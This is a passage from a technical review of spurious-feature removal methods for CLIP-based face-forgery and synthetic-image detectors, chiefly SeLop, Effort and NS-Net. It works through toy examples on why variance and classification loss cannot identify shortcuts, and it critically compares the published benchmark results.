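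A comparison with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) controls better for the number of parameters. LoRA freezes W and adds a trainable low-rank matrix that isn't tied to any of W's singular directions. For this comparison, Yan and colleagues trained synthetic-image detectors on the output of one generator and measured their average accuracy on 19 test sets.

| Rank of the trained part | LoRA | Effort |
|---|---|---|
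| 1 | 93.0% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| 16 | 91.9% | 94.5% |
| 64 | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| 256 | 91.4% | 92.1% |

Full fine-tuning reached 86.2%, and training only a linear head on frozen features reached 81.0%. Effort beat LoRA at every rank, so its advantage does not come only from having few parameters. But both methods did best at low ranks, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from changing CLIP only slightly. Training the largest singular direction, or a random one, under the same penalties would show whether the size of the singular value matters, but these ablations do not include that comparison.

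Yan and colleagues use effective rank to explain the results. Effective rank is the number of principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance in the features. In the next table, the face scores come from a column labelled "accuracy", but the scores for Effort and full fine-tuning equal those methods' AUCs on Celeb-DF-v2.

| Training | Effective rank, faces | Score, faces | Effective rank, general images | Accuracy, general images |
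|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | n/a | 479 | n/a |
| Effort | 159 | 95.6 | 316 | 95.2% |
| LoRA | 137 | 89.4 | 304 | 93.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 57 | 85.7 | 238 | 86.2% |

The methods that kept more components also scored higher. Effort left the effective rank almost unchanged on faces, but reduced it by a third on general images, nearly as much as LoRA did, so the explanation fits less well there. Three training methods are too few to show that a higher rank causes better detection.

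Yan and colleagues value CLIP for the high rank of its features, while Wang and colleagues see the low rank of its features as the source of the problem. Their measurements are compatible, because a few components can hold three quarters of the variance even if reaching 90% takes over a hundred more.

### Why variance cannot settle the question

These methods analyse different objects (features, attention maps and weights), so their assumptions do not strictly contradict one another. But they all infer a direction's role from its size. A small example shows why this inference fails without further assumptions.

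Let c be 1 for a waterbird and -1 for a landbird, and let s be 1 for a water background and -1 for a land background. In 90% of the training images, c and s are equal. Network A represents each image as (c, 3s), and network B represents it as (3c, s). The two representations contain the same information, and a head can cancel the factor of three with a smaller weight.

For network A, the covariance matrix has rows (1, 2.4) and (2.4, 9). Its first principal component is (0.27, 0.96), which is mostly background and accounts for 97% of the variance. Removing it leaves 0.96c - 0.80s, whose sign always matches the bird. For network B, the first component is (0.96, 0.27), which is mostly bird and also accounts for 97% of the variance. Removing it leaves 0.96s - 0.80c, whose sign always matches the background. The table shows the accuracy of a new linear head when each bird appears equally often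 on both backgrounds.

| Part of the representation kept | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the first component | 100% | 50% |
| The first component only | 50% | 100% |

The largest direction is spurious in network A and causal in network B. PCA does not use the labels, so the variances cannot distinguish the two cases. The variance of s would also stay the same if the backgrounds stopped matching the birds, which is when the background becomes harmful.

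Even in network A, the success is fragile. The remaining quantity has a magnitude of only 0.16 when bird and background match, compared with 1.76 when they don't. A little noise would therefore cause errors mainly on the common images, where the two match, as happens with the erasure methods on Waterbirds.

Variance could still help identify spurious features if networks tended to represent them with more variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) gives some reason to expect this. They trained small networks on strings of 32 binary inputs to report two independent features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden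 layer. The first two principal components showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature, and the hard feature appeared in later components.

The gap arises partly because networks learn the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature beforehand, the gap narrowed. It disappeared only when they also counted variance from every pattern of the four inputs that determine the hard feature, which accounts for the many ways a network can represent that feature.

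A background that is easier to recognise than a bird may well dominate the variance for that reason, which would make the highest-variance directions a reasonable place to look for shortcuts. But variance would then reflect how easy a feature is to recognise, and could not distinguish an easy causal feature from an easy spurious one. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the choice of architecture, optimiser and task can shift or even reverse the bias towards easier features.

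### What CLIP's leading components encode

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) provides more direct evidence about CLIP, using an image generator that turns CLIP representations back into pictures. Reconstructions from the early principal components preserved the types of object in a scene, and later components added the objects' shapes and exact form. *LiteEmbed* (2026) reports a similar order in CLIP's representations of text. The first component separated broad categories, such as a cat breed from a type of car, while the fourth was better at separating one cat breed from another.

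Both results fit the idea that the leading components hold general content, such as the type of object, and that subtle traces of forgery are in other components. But the leading components aren't spurious in general, since most image classifiers need that information.

A third measurement gave the opposite result. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, ran PCA on CLIP representations of a mixed collection of human and AI-generated paintings. The two groups largely separated along the first two components, although PCA was given no labels. The separation appeared with many generators and largely remained after converting the images to greyscale and shrinking them to 112 × 112 pixels. In this collection, removing the leading components would remove much of the signal useful for detecting AI-generated paintings.

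Asperti also found that the first component responds to more than visible content. Deliberately chosen changes of at most 5% of the full brightness range per pixel moved one painting from 0.03 to 0.43 along this component, while the starting positions of the four paintings tested spanned only about 0.5. Neural networks are often sensitive to such changes, so this result does not show what the component normally encodes, but it makes it risky to assume that a large component responds only to large, obvious features of an image.

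The result may not carry over to deepfakes, for two reasons. Asperti studied fully generated images, whereas a face swap alters one region of a real picture. Asperti also notes that the components are specific to this collection of paintings and are not general to CLIP. If human and generated paintings differ in their subjects, PCA could separate them by subject.

A more decisive test for faces would be to train classifiers to predict identity, background and forgery from the first 32 components, and then from the rest. Wang and colleagues do not report such a test for the components found by PCA.

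### Using captions to identify content

In *NS-Net* (2025), Jiazhen Yan, Fan Wang and colleagues use captions instead of variance to identify an image's content. They first compared 1,000 real photographs with 1,000 generated images. CLIP's features formed clearly separate clusters for real and generated images when the generated images had unrelated subjects, but the clusters overlapped when the prompts described the real photographs. Some of CLIP's apparent ability to detect generated images may therefore come from differences in subject, which could also affect Asperti's result.

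The detector NS-Net uses a captioning model to describe each image and encodes the captions with CLIP. For each batch of images, it computes the SVD of a matrix V whose rows are the encoded captions. It then forms Q from the right singular vectors with non-zero singular values and applies I - QQ^T to the image features. NS-Net removes all of these directions, however small their singular values, so it uses the SVD only to find the span of the encoded captions. A batch of 32 images gives at most 32 directions, and the removed subspace changes with the captions.

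The projection lowered CLIP's accuracy at recognising ImageNet's 1,000 categories from 72.0% to 15.4%, which shows a large loss of content. But the test classifies images by comparing them with encoded category names, and the projection targets the kind of direction these encodings give. A classifier trained on the projected features might be more accurate.

NS-Net also fine-tunes CLIP, selects informative patches and uses a contrastive loss, which draws features with the same label together. The table shows average accuracy on two benchmarks of generated images, with and without the projection.

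| Version | AIGCDetectBench | AIGIBench |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| Baseline with projection | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| Full method without projection | 87.5% | 80.4% |
| Full method | 93.2% | 87.0% |

The projection helped in both settings. The choice of directions seems to matter, since using captions from a different model, ClipCap, lowered the full method's scores to 91.2% and 82.7%. Removing random subspaces of the same rank would be a stronger test of whether it does.

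Adding NS-Net's projection to an existing detector that puts a linear head on frozen CLIP features also raised average accuracy on eight diffusion generators from 66.8% to 80.7%. But these figures cover only fake images, so some of the gain could come from a greater tendency to call any image fake.

NS-Net removes the content that Effort is meant to preserve, yet both improved detection, possibly because they intervene at different stages. Effort protects weights that CLIP uses to compute its features, including any that help reveal a forgery. NS-Net removes content from the features after CLIP has computed them, when the head no longer needs information about what the picture shows.

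## Learning the subspace from the classification loss alone

Wang, Hu and colleagues introduced SeLop, a face forgery detector, in January 2026. It learns the subspace by minimising the ordinary classification loss on its training data. It uses no environments or labels for the spurious factor, so it is easy to apply to any labelled dataset. But a shortcut also lowers the training loss, so it isn't obvious why minimising that loss would remove the shortcut.

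### The algorithm

SeLop is built on ViT-L/14, a 24-layer version of CLIP's image encoder. The encoder represents each patch of the image with a vector of 1,024 numbers, called a patch token. It also has a class token of the same size, which summarises the whole image. In each layer, a transformer block lets the tokens exchange information through attention. The head takes only the class token as input, so a patch affects the result only through its effect on the class token.

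Wang and colleagues edit the last 12 layers. Each has its own trainable 1,024 × 32 matrix A, and the edit works as follows:

1. Compute the QR decomposition A = QR, where Q has 32 perpendicular unit columns and R is a 32 × 32 upper triangular matrix.
2. Put the patch tokens in the rows of a matrix X, and replace X with X - XQQ^T. This applies the projection I - QQ^T to every patch token.
3. Leave the class token unchanged, and let CLIP's frozen block process all the tokens.

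A linear head then classifies the class token as real or fake. Training adjusts the head and the 12 matrices to minimise the cross-entropy loss of this classification.

The QR decomposition takes the columns of A in order, subtracts from each its components along the columns of Q already found, and scales the remainder to unit length to give the next column of Q. Suppose A has columns (3, 4, 0) and (5, 0, 3). The first becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0). The second has a component of 3 along that vector, and subtracting this leaves (3.2, -2.4, 3), which has length 5 and becomes (0.64, -0.48, 0.6). The optimiser can therefore change A freely while Q stays exactly orthonormal, whereas Effort only penalises departures from orthogonality.

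The matrices have 12 × 1,024 × 32 = 393,216 entries, which matches the 0.39 million trainable parameters that Wang and colleagues report. The head adds about 2,000. The first version of the paper gives 0.43 million, which would fit 13 matrices instead of 12. The projection depends only on the subspace, not on the basis chosen for it, so some of these parameters are redundant. A 32-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-dimensional space has 32 × 992 = 31,744 degrees of freedom, so all 12 layers have 380,928, about 0.1% of the size of the encoder.

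### How removed information can return

SeLop never projects the class token, which is the only input to the head. Before the edits begin, the class token gathers information from unedited patches over 12 layers. Each transformer block adds its output to a token instead of replacing it, so this information can reach the head directly. Patch tokens in later layers can also copy it from the class token through attention.

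Information can return to the patch tokens in another way. If F is what a block adds to a projected token, the result is:

(I - QQ^T)x + F

The first term has no component in the removed subspace, but F can add one. Suppose the projection deletes the first coordinate of (5, 1), leaving (0, 1), and the next block adds twice the second coordinate to the first. The token becomes (2, 1). If the two coordinates were correlated before the projection, the first now carries some of the deleted information again. The next layer removes its own subspace, which may be different.

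A single projection of the final class token would block both of these routes. Wang and colleagues instead project the patch tokens, which guarantees only that each patch token has no component in the chosen subspace at the moment of the edit. The head may still have access to the spurious factor.

### The causal model

In the equations of the revised paper, as noted earlier, the label Y depends only on the forgery traces Z_c and noise, so the path that SeLop is said to cut, U → Z_s → Y, does not exist. The confounder U links the spurious factors Z_s to the label only through the path:

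Z_s ← U → Z_c → Y

On this path, Z_s carries no further information about Y once Z_c is known, so a network that could detect the forgery traces perfectly would gain nothing from the identity or background. The training loss would then be the same with or without the spurious factors, and minimizing it would not push the network to remove them.

If the network extracts the traces imperfectly, the spurious factors help predict what it missed. Removing them then raises the lowest loss that a sufficiently flexible classifier can reach. Under this causal model, removing spurious factors therefore either leaves that minimum unchanged or raises it. If training on the classification loss does favor removing them, the reason must be the limits of the frozen network or of the training data.

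### The argument for a low-rank subspace

In the first version, Wang and colleagues support the method with a first-order expansion, an assumption of independent factors and a bound on rank. In outline, the expansion approximates a representation x near a typical point x_0 as:

x ≈ x_0 + J_c z_c + J_s z_s

z_c and z_s measure how far the causal and spurious factors are from their typical values, and the matrices J_c and J_s contain the derivatives of x with respect to them. If the two sets of factors are independent, the covariance matrix of x splits into a causal and a spurious part:

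Cov(x) ≈ J_c Cov(z_c) J_c^T + J_s Cov(z_s) J_s^T

With k spurious factors, J_s has k columns, so the spurious part has rank at most k. If k is much smaller than 1,024, a low-rank subspace contains all the spurious variation.

A first-order expansion is accurate only for small changes, and the difference between two people's faces is not small. Suppose two coordinates of the representation are cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the angle of the head. Near θ = 0, only the second coordinate changes noticeably, so the expansion gives one direction. Over a wide range of angles, this single factor changes both coordinates.

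The independence assumption conflicts with the problem SeLop is meant to solve. If Z_s were independent of Z_c, it would also be independent of a label that depends only on Z_c and noise, so there would be no spurious correlation. But the rank bound doesn't need this assumption, because J_s z_s always lies in the span of the k columns of J_s. Independence is needed only to split the covariance matrix into two parts.

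The bound also applies to forgery traces. If a few manipulation methods leave a few kinds of trace, J_c has low rank too, so low rank alone does not show that a subspace is spurious. An orthogonal projection also leaves the causal part intact only if the columns of J_c are perpendicular to those of J_s, which the argument does not establish. Even if a suitable subspace exists, a separate argument is needed to show that minimising the classification loss finds it.

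### Which features the loss removes

Wang and colleagues say that removing the subspace forces the model to rely on authentic causal factors. This is harder to accept because no part of the objective works against shortcuts. SeLop trains both the projection and the head to minimise the same task-label loss, whereas RLACE trains the projection to maximise the loss of a classifier that predicts the spurious label.

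The gradient shows what this means for a single direction. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to a representation x. Deleting the component of x along a unit vector u changes the loss by approximately:

-(u · x)(u · g)

Training favours removing u if this quantity is negative on average over the training set. The quantity is usually positive for a direction that helps the classifier, whether causal or spurious.

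Suppose that one feature, c, reflects forgery traces and agrees with the label in 90% of training cases. Another, s, reflects the lighting and agrees with the label in 95%. Both take the values 1 and -1, and given the label, their errors are independent. If the projection must remove one of the two, the best head on the other predicts the label with 90% or 95% confidence. The cross-entropy loss is then:

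- keeping s: -0.95 ln 0.95 - 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.199
- keeping c: -0.90 ln 0.90 - 0.10 ln 0.10 = 0.325

Training therefore removes the causal feature. On a new dataset where the lighting is unrelated to the label, the detector's accuracy falls to 50%, while a detector that kept the causal feature would still score 90%.

A learned subspace doesn't have to follow either axis, and training can do better by choosing one between them. The best linear score that uses both features is:

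c ln(0.90/0.10) + s ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.20c + 2.94s

A projection that removes the perpendicular direction, approximately (0.80, -0.60), leaves this score unchanged.

| Direction removed | Training loss | Training accuracy | Accuracy without the lighting link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal feature | 0.199 | 95% | 50% |
| Spurious feature | 0.325 | 90% | 90% |
| (0.80, -0.60) | 0.119 | 95% | 50% |

The last option has the lowest loss, but its score always has the same sign as s, so it makes the same decisions as a detector that uses only the lighting.

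The same reasoning applies to any linear head that separates two classes at the last layer. The head uses one direction, w, which leaves 1,023 perpendicular directions in a 1,024-dimensional space. A projection can remove any 32 of these without affecting the best score. It can't improve that score either, because a head on projected features is equivalent to a head with different weights on the original ones. At the last layer, the classification loss therefore provides no training signal for removing a shortcut that the best head uses.

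If the percentages were exchanged, making the causal feature the more reliable one, a projection that had to remove one feature would remove the lighting. But this would be good luck, because the loss would still favor the better predictor, which would only happen to be causal.

### Two explanations for the same data

More training data of the same kind would not solve this problem. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan et al., 2022) shows this with two processes that produce identical data but have different causal features.

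 In both, two binary features X_1 and X_2 accompany a label, and the data come equally from two environments:

- **X_1 is causal.** It agrees with the label in 75% of cases in both environments, while X_2 agrees in 80% of cases in one and 90% in the other.
- **X_2 is causal.** It agrees with the label in 85% of cases in both environments, while X_1 agrees in 80% of cases in one and 70% in the other.

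Once the environments are mixed, both processes produce each combination of the two features and the label equally often, with X_1 agreeing with the label in 75% of cases and X_2 in 85%. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that no method can identify the spurious features from inputs and labels alone without further assumptions.

They also tested it on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape is causal, but Arjovsky and colleagues designed the dataset so that a model trained to minimise training error tends to rely on colour. Lin and colleagues built a second version in which colour is causal and shape is spurious. The table shows accuracy on test data where the spurious feature usually disagrees with the label. EIIL infers the environments from the errors of an ordinary network.

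| Method | Shape is causal | Colour is causal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, environments inferred | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, environments given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Ordinary training reached almost the same training accuracy on the two versions, 86.4% and 86.3%, so the difference between them could not be seen from training accuracy. EIIL succeeded on the first version because its assumption about which feature is spurious happened to be correct, and it failed on the second because that assumption was wrong. Only IRM, which was given the environments, did well on both.

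The theorem does not rule out that SeLop works, because using a frozen CLIP encoder and a low-rank edit already makes assumptions about the problem. If SeLop does remove shortcuts, it must be because of those assumptions, since the loss uses only images and labels.

Lin and colleagues' solution, ZIN, uses an additional variable, such as when or where each example was collected. It divides the data by this variable into environments in which the classifier's best weights differ as much as possible, and penalises features that cause these differences. For forged faces, the variable might be the manipulation method or the source video.

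### How the projection could still help

SeLop edits the middle of a frozen network, where the argument about the last layer does not apply. Suppose a frozen layer computes t = c + 2n, where c and n are each 1 or -1. The causal feature c always matches the label, and n is a nuisance feature, such as head pose, that is unrelated to the label. Since t has the same sign as n, a logistic regression classifier trained on t is right only half the time. Projecting out n before this layer leaves t = c, and accuracy rises to 100%.

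In this case, the training loss favours the right edit, and the benefit should carry over to new data. But n doesn't predict the label, so it is not a spurious factor in the usual sense. The projection removes variation that interferes with classification, much as nuisance attribute projection does for speaker recognition.

The same mechanism can remove a real shortcut if the causal feature c is reliable enough. If we replace n with a feature s that agrees with the label in 95% of cases, accuracy is 95% with s and 100% without it, so training removes s. If c agreed with the label in only 90% of cases, removing s would raise the loss from about 0.13 to 0.325, so training would keep s.

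Face forgery detection may be a favourable case. Wang and colleagues train on FaceForensics++, in which each fake is an altered version of a real video, so similar backgrounds appear with both labels. Much of the variation in background may therefore be a nuisance rather than a shortcut. This would explain why removing it helps, but the usual description of SeLop as a method that removes spurious correlations would then be partly wrong.

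Normalisation may also contribute. Each CLIP block rescales its input tokens to a standard size. If a projection removed 75% of a token's squared length, this rescaling would roughly double what remained. That could make faint traces of forgery easier for later layers to use, even if the removed directions had no correlation with the label.

Freezing the network also limits how closely it can fit the training fakes. Full fine-tuning can create new features that recognise particular artefacts, and Yan and colleagues found that ordinary networks did this within a few iterations. SeLop can only remove directions and let the existing blocks process what is left. Effort and LoRA also did best when they changed CLIP only slightly, so part of SeLop's benefit may come from making a small change, regardless of which directions it removes.

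### SeLop as representation fine-tuning

SeLop's edit is a special case of a method that researchers had already developed for adapting language models. *ReFT* (2024) introduces low-rank linear subspace representation fine-tuning (LoReFT), which keeps a network frozen and changes its representations with the formula:

h + R^T(Wh + b - Rh)

Here h is a d-dimensional representation, and R is an r × d matrix with orthonormal rows. The term -R^T Rh removes the part of h in the subspace spanned by those rows, and R^T(Wh + b) adds a learned replacement there. Setting W and b to zero leaves h - R^T Rh. With Q = R^T, this is (I - QQ^T)h, the edit that SeLop applies to each patch token. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) writes LoReFT with a matrix of orthonormal columns, which corresponds directly to Q.

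LoReFT comes from a technique for finding out what a subspace encodes. An interchange intervention runs a network on two inputs and replaces the part of one representation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of the other:

h + R^T(Rh′ - Rh)

h′ is the representation of the second input. Researchers choose R so that the output changes in the way they expect if the subspace encodes a particular concept. They therefore have to state the concept and its expected effect in advance. LoReFT keeps the form of the edit but learns R, W and b from the task loss, so its subspace no longer has a stated meaning. The same is true of SeLop.

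Experiments in *ReFT* give some idea of what learned edits of this kind can do. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems for two sizes of the language model LLaMA.

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant, h + R^T b | 31.3% | 39.5% |
| Replace with a constant, h + R^T(b - Rh) | 37.1% | 47.4% |
| Full LoReFT | 42.6% | 49.6% |

The middle row is the closest to SeLop, which replaces the component with zero. Deleting the old component before adding the constant improved accuracy by about 6 and 8 points. We can't tell from this task whether the deleted directions are spurious, so better accuracy after a learned deletion is weak evidence that the deletion removed a shortcut. The comparison is imperfect because the settings were tuned for full LoReFT and the test problems were similar to the training problems.

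The constant b also allows a simple variation on SeLop. Setting a component to zero when its average is far from zero can give the frozen blocks inputs unlike any they received in pretraining. With b = Rμ, where μ is the average representation, the edit would set the component to its average instead, as LEACE does.

LoReFT can do well with very few parameters. On eight sets of commonsense questions, it raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy to 80.2%, versus 74.7% for LoRA, while training about a twenty-seventh as many parameters. On the arithmetic problems, it scored below LoRA's 46.9%. *ReFT* recommends starting with a rank below 32, such as 4, because higher ranks don't always help. Rank-4 LoReFT is still a competitive baseline in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*.

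A small number of parameters does not prevent memorisation, however. In another experiment in *ReFT*, an edit with r = 1, a constant replacement and only 4,097 parameters, applied to one token in one layer, made LLaMA 7B reproduce up to 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The model had probably learned much of the book already, since it could reproduce random sequences of only up to 128 tokens. But an edit of the same size could also store up to 256 arbitrary input-output pairs. SeLop has less freedom at each rank because it has no constant to learn, but it has 32 directions in each of 12 layers, so its size alone does not show that it avoids features peculiar to the training set.

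### Learned subspaces without deletion

Other methods learn orthogonal subspaces but keep all of them. *Layer-Centric Factors of Variation Disentanglement for Task- and Model-Agnostic Generalization* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Orthogonal Subspaces Projection (OSP) layer, which is meant to separate factors such as an object's colour, shape and size in a network's intermediate layers.

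Like SeLop, the OSP layer gets its directions from a QR decomposition. Here Q is a square m × m matrix, and Jung and colleagues divide it into k blocks of d columns, so that kd = m. For a feature vector v, the layer computes z_i = Q_i^T v for each block Q_i and concatenates the results into a vector of the original length. In the accompanying code, GIST-IRR's *Orthogonal Subspace Projection Layers*, a layer with 100 outputs and a subspace size of 20 has five subspaces.

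Since Q is square and orthogonal, Qz = v, so the layer loses no information and changes only the coordinates in which the next layer receives the features. If a linear layer with weights W produces v, a single linear layer with weights Q^T W could compute the same output. Any benefit must therefore come from how the arrangement affects training. Jung and colleagues report better generalisation in image classification, object detection, text classification and other tasks, but this does not show that each subspace holds a separate factor.

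*JEPA-Anything* (2026) uses a similar division for models that predict representations. A penalty keeps the subspaces approximately orthogonal, because several could otherwise learn the same directions. If the subspaces are exactly orthogonal and together span the space, they preserve all the information in the original representation.

Keeping every subspace makes a mistake in the division less harmful, since later layers can still combine the parts. SeLop deletes 32 of the 1,024 directions from each patch token at each edited layer. Later blocks can write into those directions again, but only with information that remains elsewhere in the tokens, so SeLop depends more on choosing the right directions. But a layer that keeps everything also keeps the shortcuts, and a head trained on the same data can still use them.

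## Results on face forgery benchmarks

The main evidence for SeLop is its performance on forged videos from outside its training set. Wang and colleagues report that SeLop has the highest average AUC of the detectors they compare. But its lead over the best of the others is small and depends on which detectors the tables include and how the researchers chose SeLop's settings.

### The training and test data

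Like most developers of face forgery detectors, Wang and colleagues train on FaceForensics++, which contains 1,000 real videos and 4,000 fakes, 1,000 from each of four methods. Deepfakes and FaceSwap replace one person's face with another's, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures keep the person but change the facial expression. The researchers then test the detector on other datasets without further training.

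| Test dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| Celeb-DF-v1 | 408 real and 795 fake videos |
| Celeb-DF-v2 | 590 real and 5,639 fake videos, including those in v1 |
| DFDC (Deepfake Detection Challenge) | over 100,000 videos, of which only the test set is used |
| DFDCP (preview version of DFDC) | about 5,000 videos |
| DFD (Google's DeepFakeDetection) | 363 real and 3,071 fake videos |

These datasets differ in their people, recording conditions and forgery methods, so a detector can't do well by memorising its training fakes. SeLop's AUC on Celeb-DF-v2 was 0.999 when Wang and colleagues trained it on that dataset, but no higher than 0.948 when they trained it on FaceForensics++.

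A second test uses fakes from DF40, a newer collection. These fakes come from the same source videos as those in FaceForensics++, so the forgery method changes while the people and cameras stay the same. Wang and colleagues report results for eight DF40 methods, all face swaps.

Two features of the protocol already limit the use of spurious factors. First, the software crops each frame to the face plus a small margin, so little of the background remains. Second, every fake in FaceForensics++ has a real counterpart with the same background. To measure the effect of this pairing, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, drew 20 training sets from FaceForensics++ in which each fake had its real counterpart and 20 in which none did, with equal numbers of videos. The average AUC over 14 other datasets was 0.900 with pairs and 0.853 without.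 On Celeb-DF-v2, it was 0.915 with pairs and 0.810 without.

This supports the earlier suggestion that backgrounds in FaceForensics++ are mostly a nuisance and not a shortcut. It also shows that changing only the training data can matter more than the choice between leading detectors.

### Frame-level and video-level AUC

Detectors such as SeLop and Effort score one frame at a time. Frame-level AUC compares the scores of individual frames from fake and real videos, while video-level AUC compares the average frame score of each video.

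SeLop's AUC on Celeb-DF-v2 is 0.901 by frame and 0.948 by video. Video-level AUCs are usually higher because averaging the scores of a video's frames cancels some of the errors on single frames. Suppose two frames of a fake video score 0.5 and 0.9, and two frames of a real video score 0.2 and 0.6. The fake frame scores higher in three of the four fake-real pairs, so the frame-level AUC is 0.75. The video averages are 0.7 and 0.4, so the video-level AUC is 1. A comparison between two detectors is therefore meaningful only if both AUCs are frame-level or both are video-level.

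### SeLop's main results

The next table gives frame-level AUCs for SeLop and the two closest CLIP-based methods. Forensics-Adapter adds a second network to CLIP to detect traces left by blending a face into a picture, and Effort trains the smallest singular components of CLIP's attention weights.

| Detector | Celeb-DF-v1 | Celeb-DF-v2 | DFDC | DFDCP | DFD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
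| SeLop | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.853 | 0.905 | 0.926 | 0.902 |
| Forensics-Adapter | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.890 | 0.933 | 0.896 |
| Effort | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.825 | 0.860 | 0.932 | 0.886 |

SeLop leads on four of the five datasets, but only by 0.001 on Celeb-DF-v2, and it scores below both rivals on DFD.

Wang and colleagues ran Effort's code to produce its row because, they say, the Effort paper does not give frame-level results. Yan and colleagues do report three in that paper: 0.901 on Celeb-DF-v2, 0.923 on DFD and 0.798 on DFDC. Compared with these, the rerun was fair to Effort overall, and its DFDC score was 0.027 higher. That difference is almost as large as SeLop's lead of 0.028 over the rerun on DFDC.

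SeLop also improved two smaller versions of CLIP. On Celeb-DF-v2, the frame-level AUC rose from 0.662 to 0.788 for ViT-B/32, from 0.721 to 0.841 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.763 to 0.901 for ViT-L/14. The gains on DFDC and DFD ranged from 0.054 to 0.111. These results are good evidence that SeLop improves on unedited CLIP, but weaker evidence that the projection itself is responsible, because SeLop also has trainable parameters inside the network and unedited CLIP does not.

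SeLop's largest lead is on DDL, a recent dataset with more varied forgeries and scenes. SeLop reached an AUC of 0.933 and an accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 0.835 and 77.9% for Forensics-Adapter. The other seven detectors had AUCs between 0.503 and 0.712. Wang and colleagues did not include Effort in this test or specify what data the detectors were trained on. The AUC lead of almost 0.1 would be impressive if every detector had trained only on FaceForensics++, but much less so if only SeLop had trained on DDL.

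### Video-level comparisons

The ranking of the detectors on video-level results depends on whose figures one uses. Wang and colleagues take the scores for competing detectors from the original papers, while Yermakov and colleagues downloaded the released versions of Effort and Forensics-Adapter and retested them.

| Detector | Celeb-DF-v2 | DFDC | DFDCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLop | 0.948 | 0.877 | 0.929 |
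| Effort, published | 0.956 | 0.843 | 0.909 |
| Effort, retested | 0.932 | 0.854 | n/a |
| Forensics-Adapter, retested | 0.957 | 0.873 | n/a |

With the published figures, SeLop scores 0.008 lower than Effort on Celeb-DF-v2 and 0.034 higher on DFDC. SeLop scores higher on both datasets with the retested figures, though its lead on DFDC shrinks to 0.023.

There is another reason to be cautious about the published figures for Effort. Effort and FFD-STA, a video detector that shares several authors with it, have the same published AUCs to three decimal places on DFD, DFDC, DFDCP and FFIW, a further test dataset. This looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

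Wang and colleagues' video-level tables omit Forensics-Adapter, although it is SeLop's strongest competitor in the frame-level results. Its frame-level AUC is within 0.004 of SeLop's on DFDC and higher than SeLop's on Celeb-DF-v2. Small differences on Celeb-DF-v2 are weak evidence that one method is better, because the usual test split has only 178 real and 340 fake videos. An AUC near 0.95 on a sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.009, by a standard approximation.

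### Training on a single forgery method

Wang and colleagues also trained SeLop on one of the four FaceForensics++ methods at a time and tested it on the other three. In the next table, the best competing detector is CFM for the averages and RECCE for NeuralTextures. Both are older and do not use CLIP.

| Training fakes | SeLop, average of other three | Best rival, average | SeLop on NeuralTextures | Best rival on NeuralTextures |
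|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 0.790 | 0.692 | 0.637 | 0.772 |
| Face2Face | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.630 | 0.723 |
| FaceSwap | 0.799 | 0.653 | 0.565 | 0.581 |
| NeuralTextures | 0.809 | 0.726 | n/a | n/a |

SeLop has much higher averages than the competing methods, mainly because it transfers well between the two face-swapping methods. After training on Deepfakes, its AUC on FaceSwap was 0.980, compared with 0.549 for the best competing method. After training on FaceSwap, its AUC on Deepfakes was 0.993, compared with 0.729. But SeLop was never the best on NeuralTextures after training on another forgery method, and its AUC there was close to chance after training on FaceSwap.

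The NeuralTextures results contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the FaceSwap results, that SeLop learns a general representation and does not overfit to any one forgery pattern. A narrower explanation fits better, which is that SeLop is good at finding traces that different face swaps have in common, such as those left by blending in a new face. NeuralTextures makes subtler changes, mostly around the mouth, and may leave few of these traces. SeLop can detect NeuralTextures fakes when trained on them, with an AUC of 0.979.

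### Effort's missing results on DF40

On the eight DF40 methods, Wang and colleagues report that SeLop has the highest video-level average, 0.909, followed by ProDet at 0.867. Their table omits Effort, but Yan and colleagues report results for it on the same eight methods, also after training on FaceForensics++.

| DF40 method | SeLop | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| UniFace | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| BlendFace | 0.866 | 0.873 |
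| MobileSwap | 0.957 | 0.953 |
| e4s | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| FaceDancer | 0.880 | 0.926 |
| FSGAN | 0.952 | 0.957 |
| InSwapper | 0.897 | 0.936 |
| SimSwap | 0.856 | 0.926 |
| Average | 0.909 | 0.940 |

Effort leads on seven of the eight, so SeLop is not the best published detector on this test. A lack of comparable figures does not easily explain why Wang and colleagues omitted Effort here, because the two papers report identical scores for eight other detectors. They also cite Effort and include it in their cross-dataset tables.

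The difference of 0.031 doesn't establish that Effort's method is better, because the training set-ups differ. Both teams used ViT-L/14, the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of 32 images. But Yan and colleagues took 8 frames from each training video and blurred and compressed the images, a common way to make a detector less sensitive to picture quality. Wang and colleagues took 32 frames and mention no such alterations. Training both detectors on identical data would show how much of the gap is due to these differences.

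The same omission affects Wang and colleagues' smaller claim that SeLop achieves the best performance with the fewest trainable parameters (0.39 million). Effort has about half as many (0.19 million).

### How much the rank and number of layers matter

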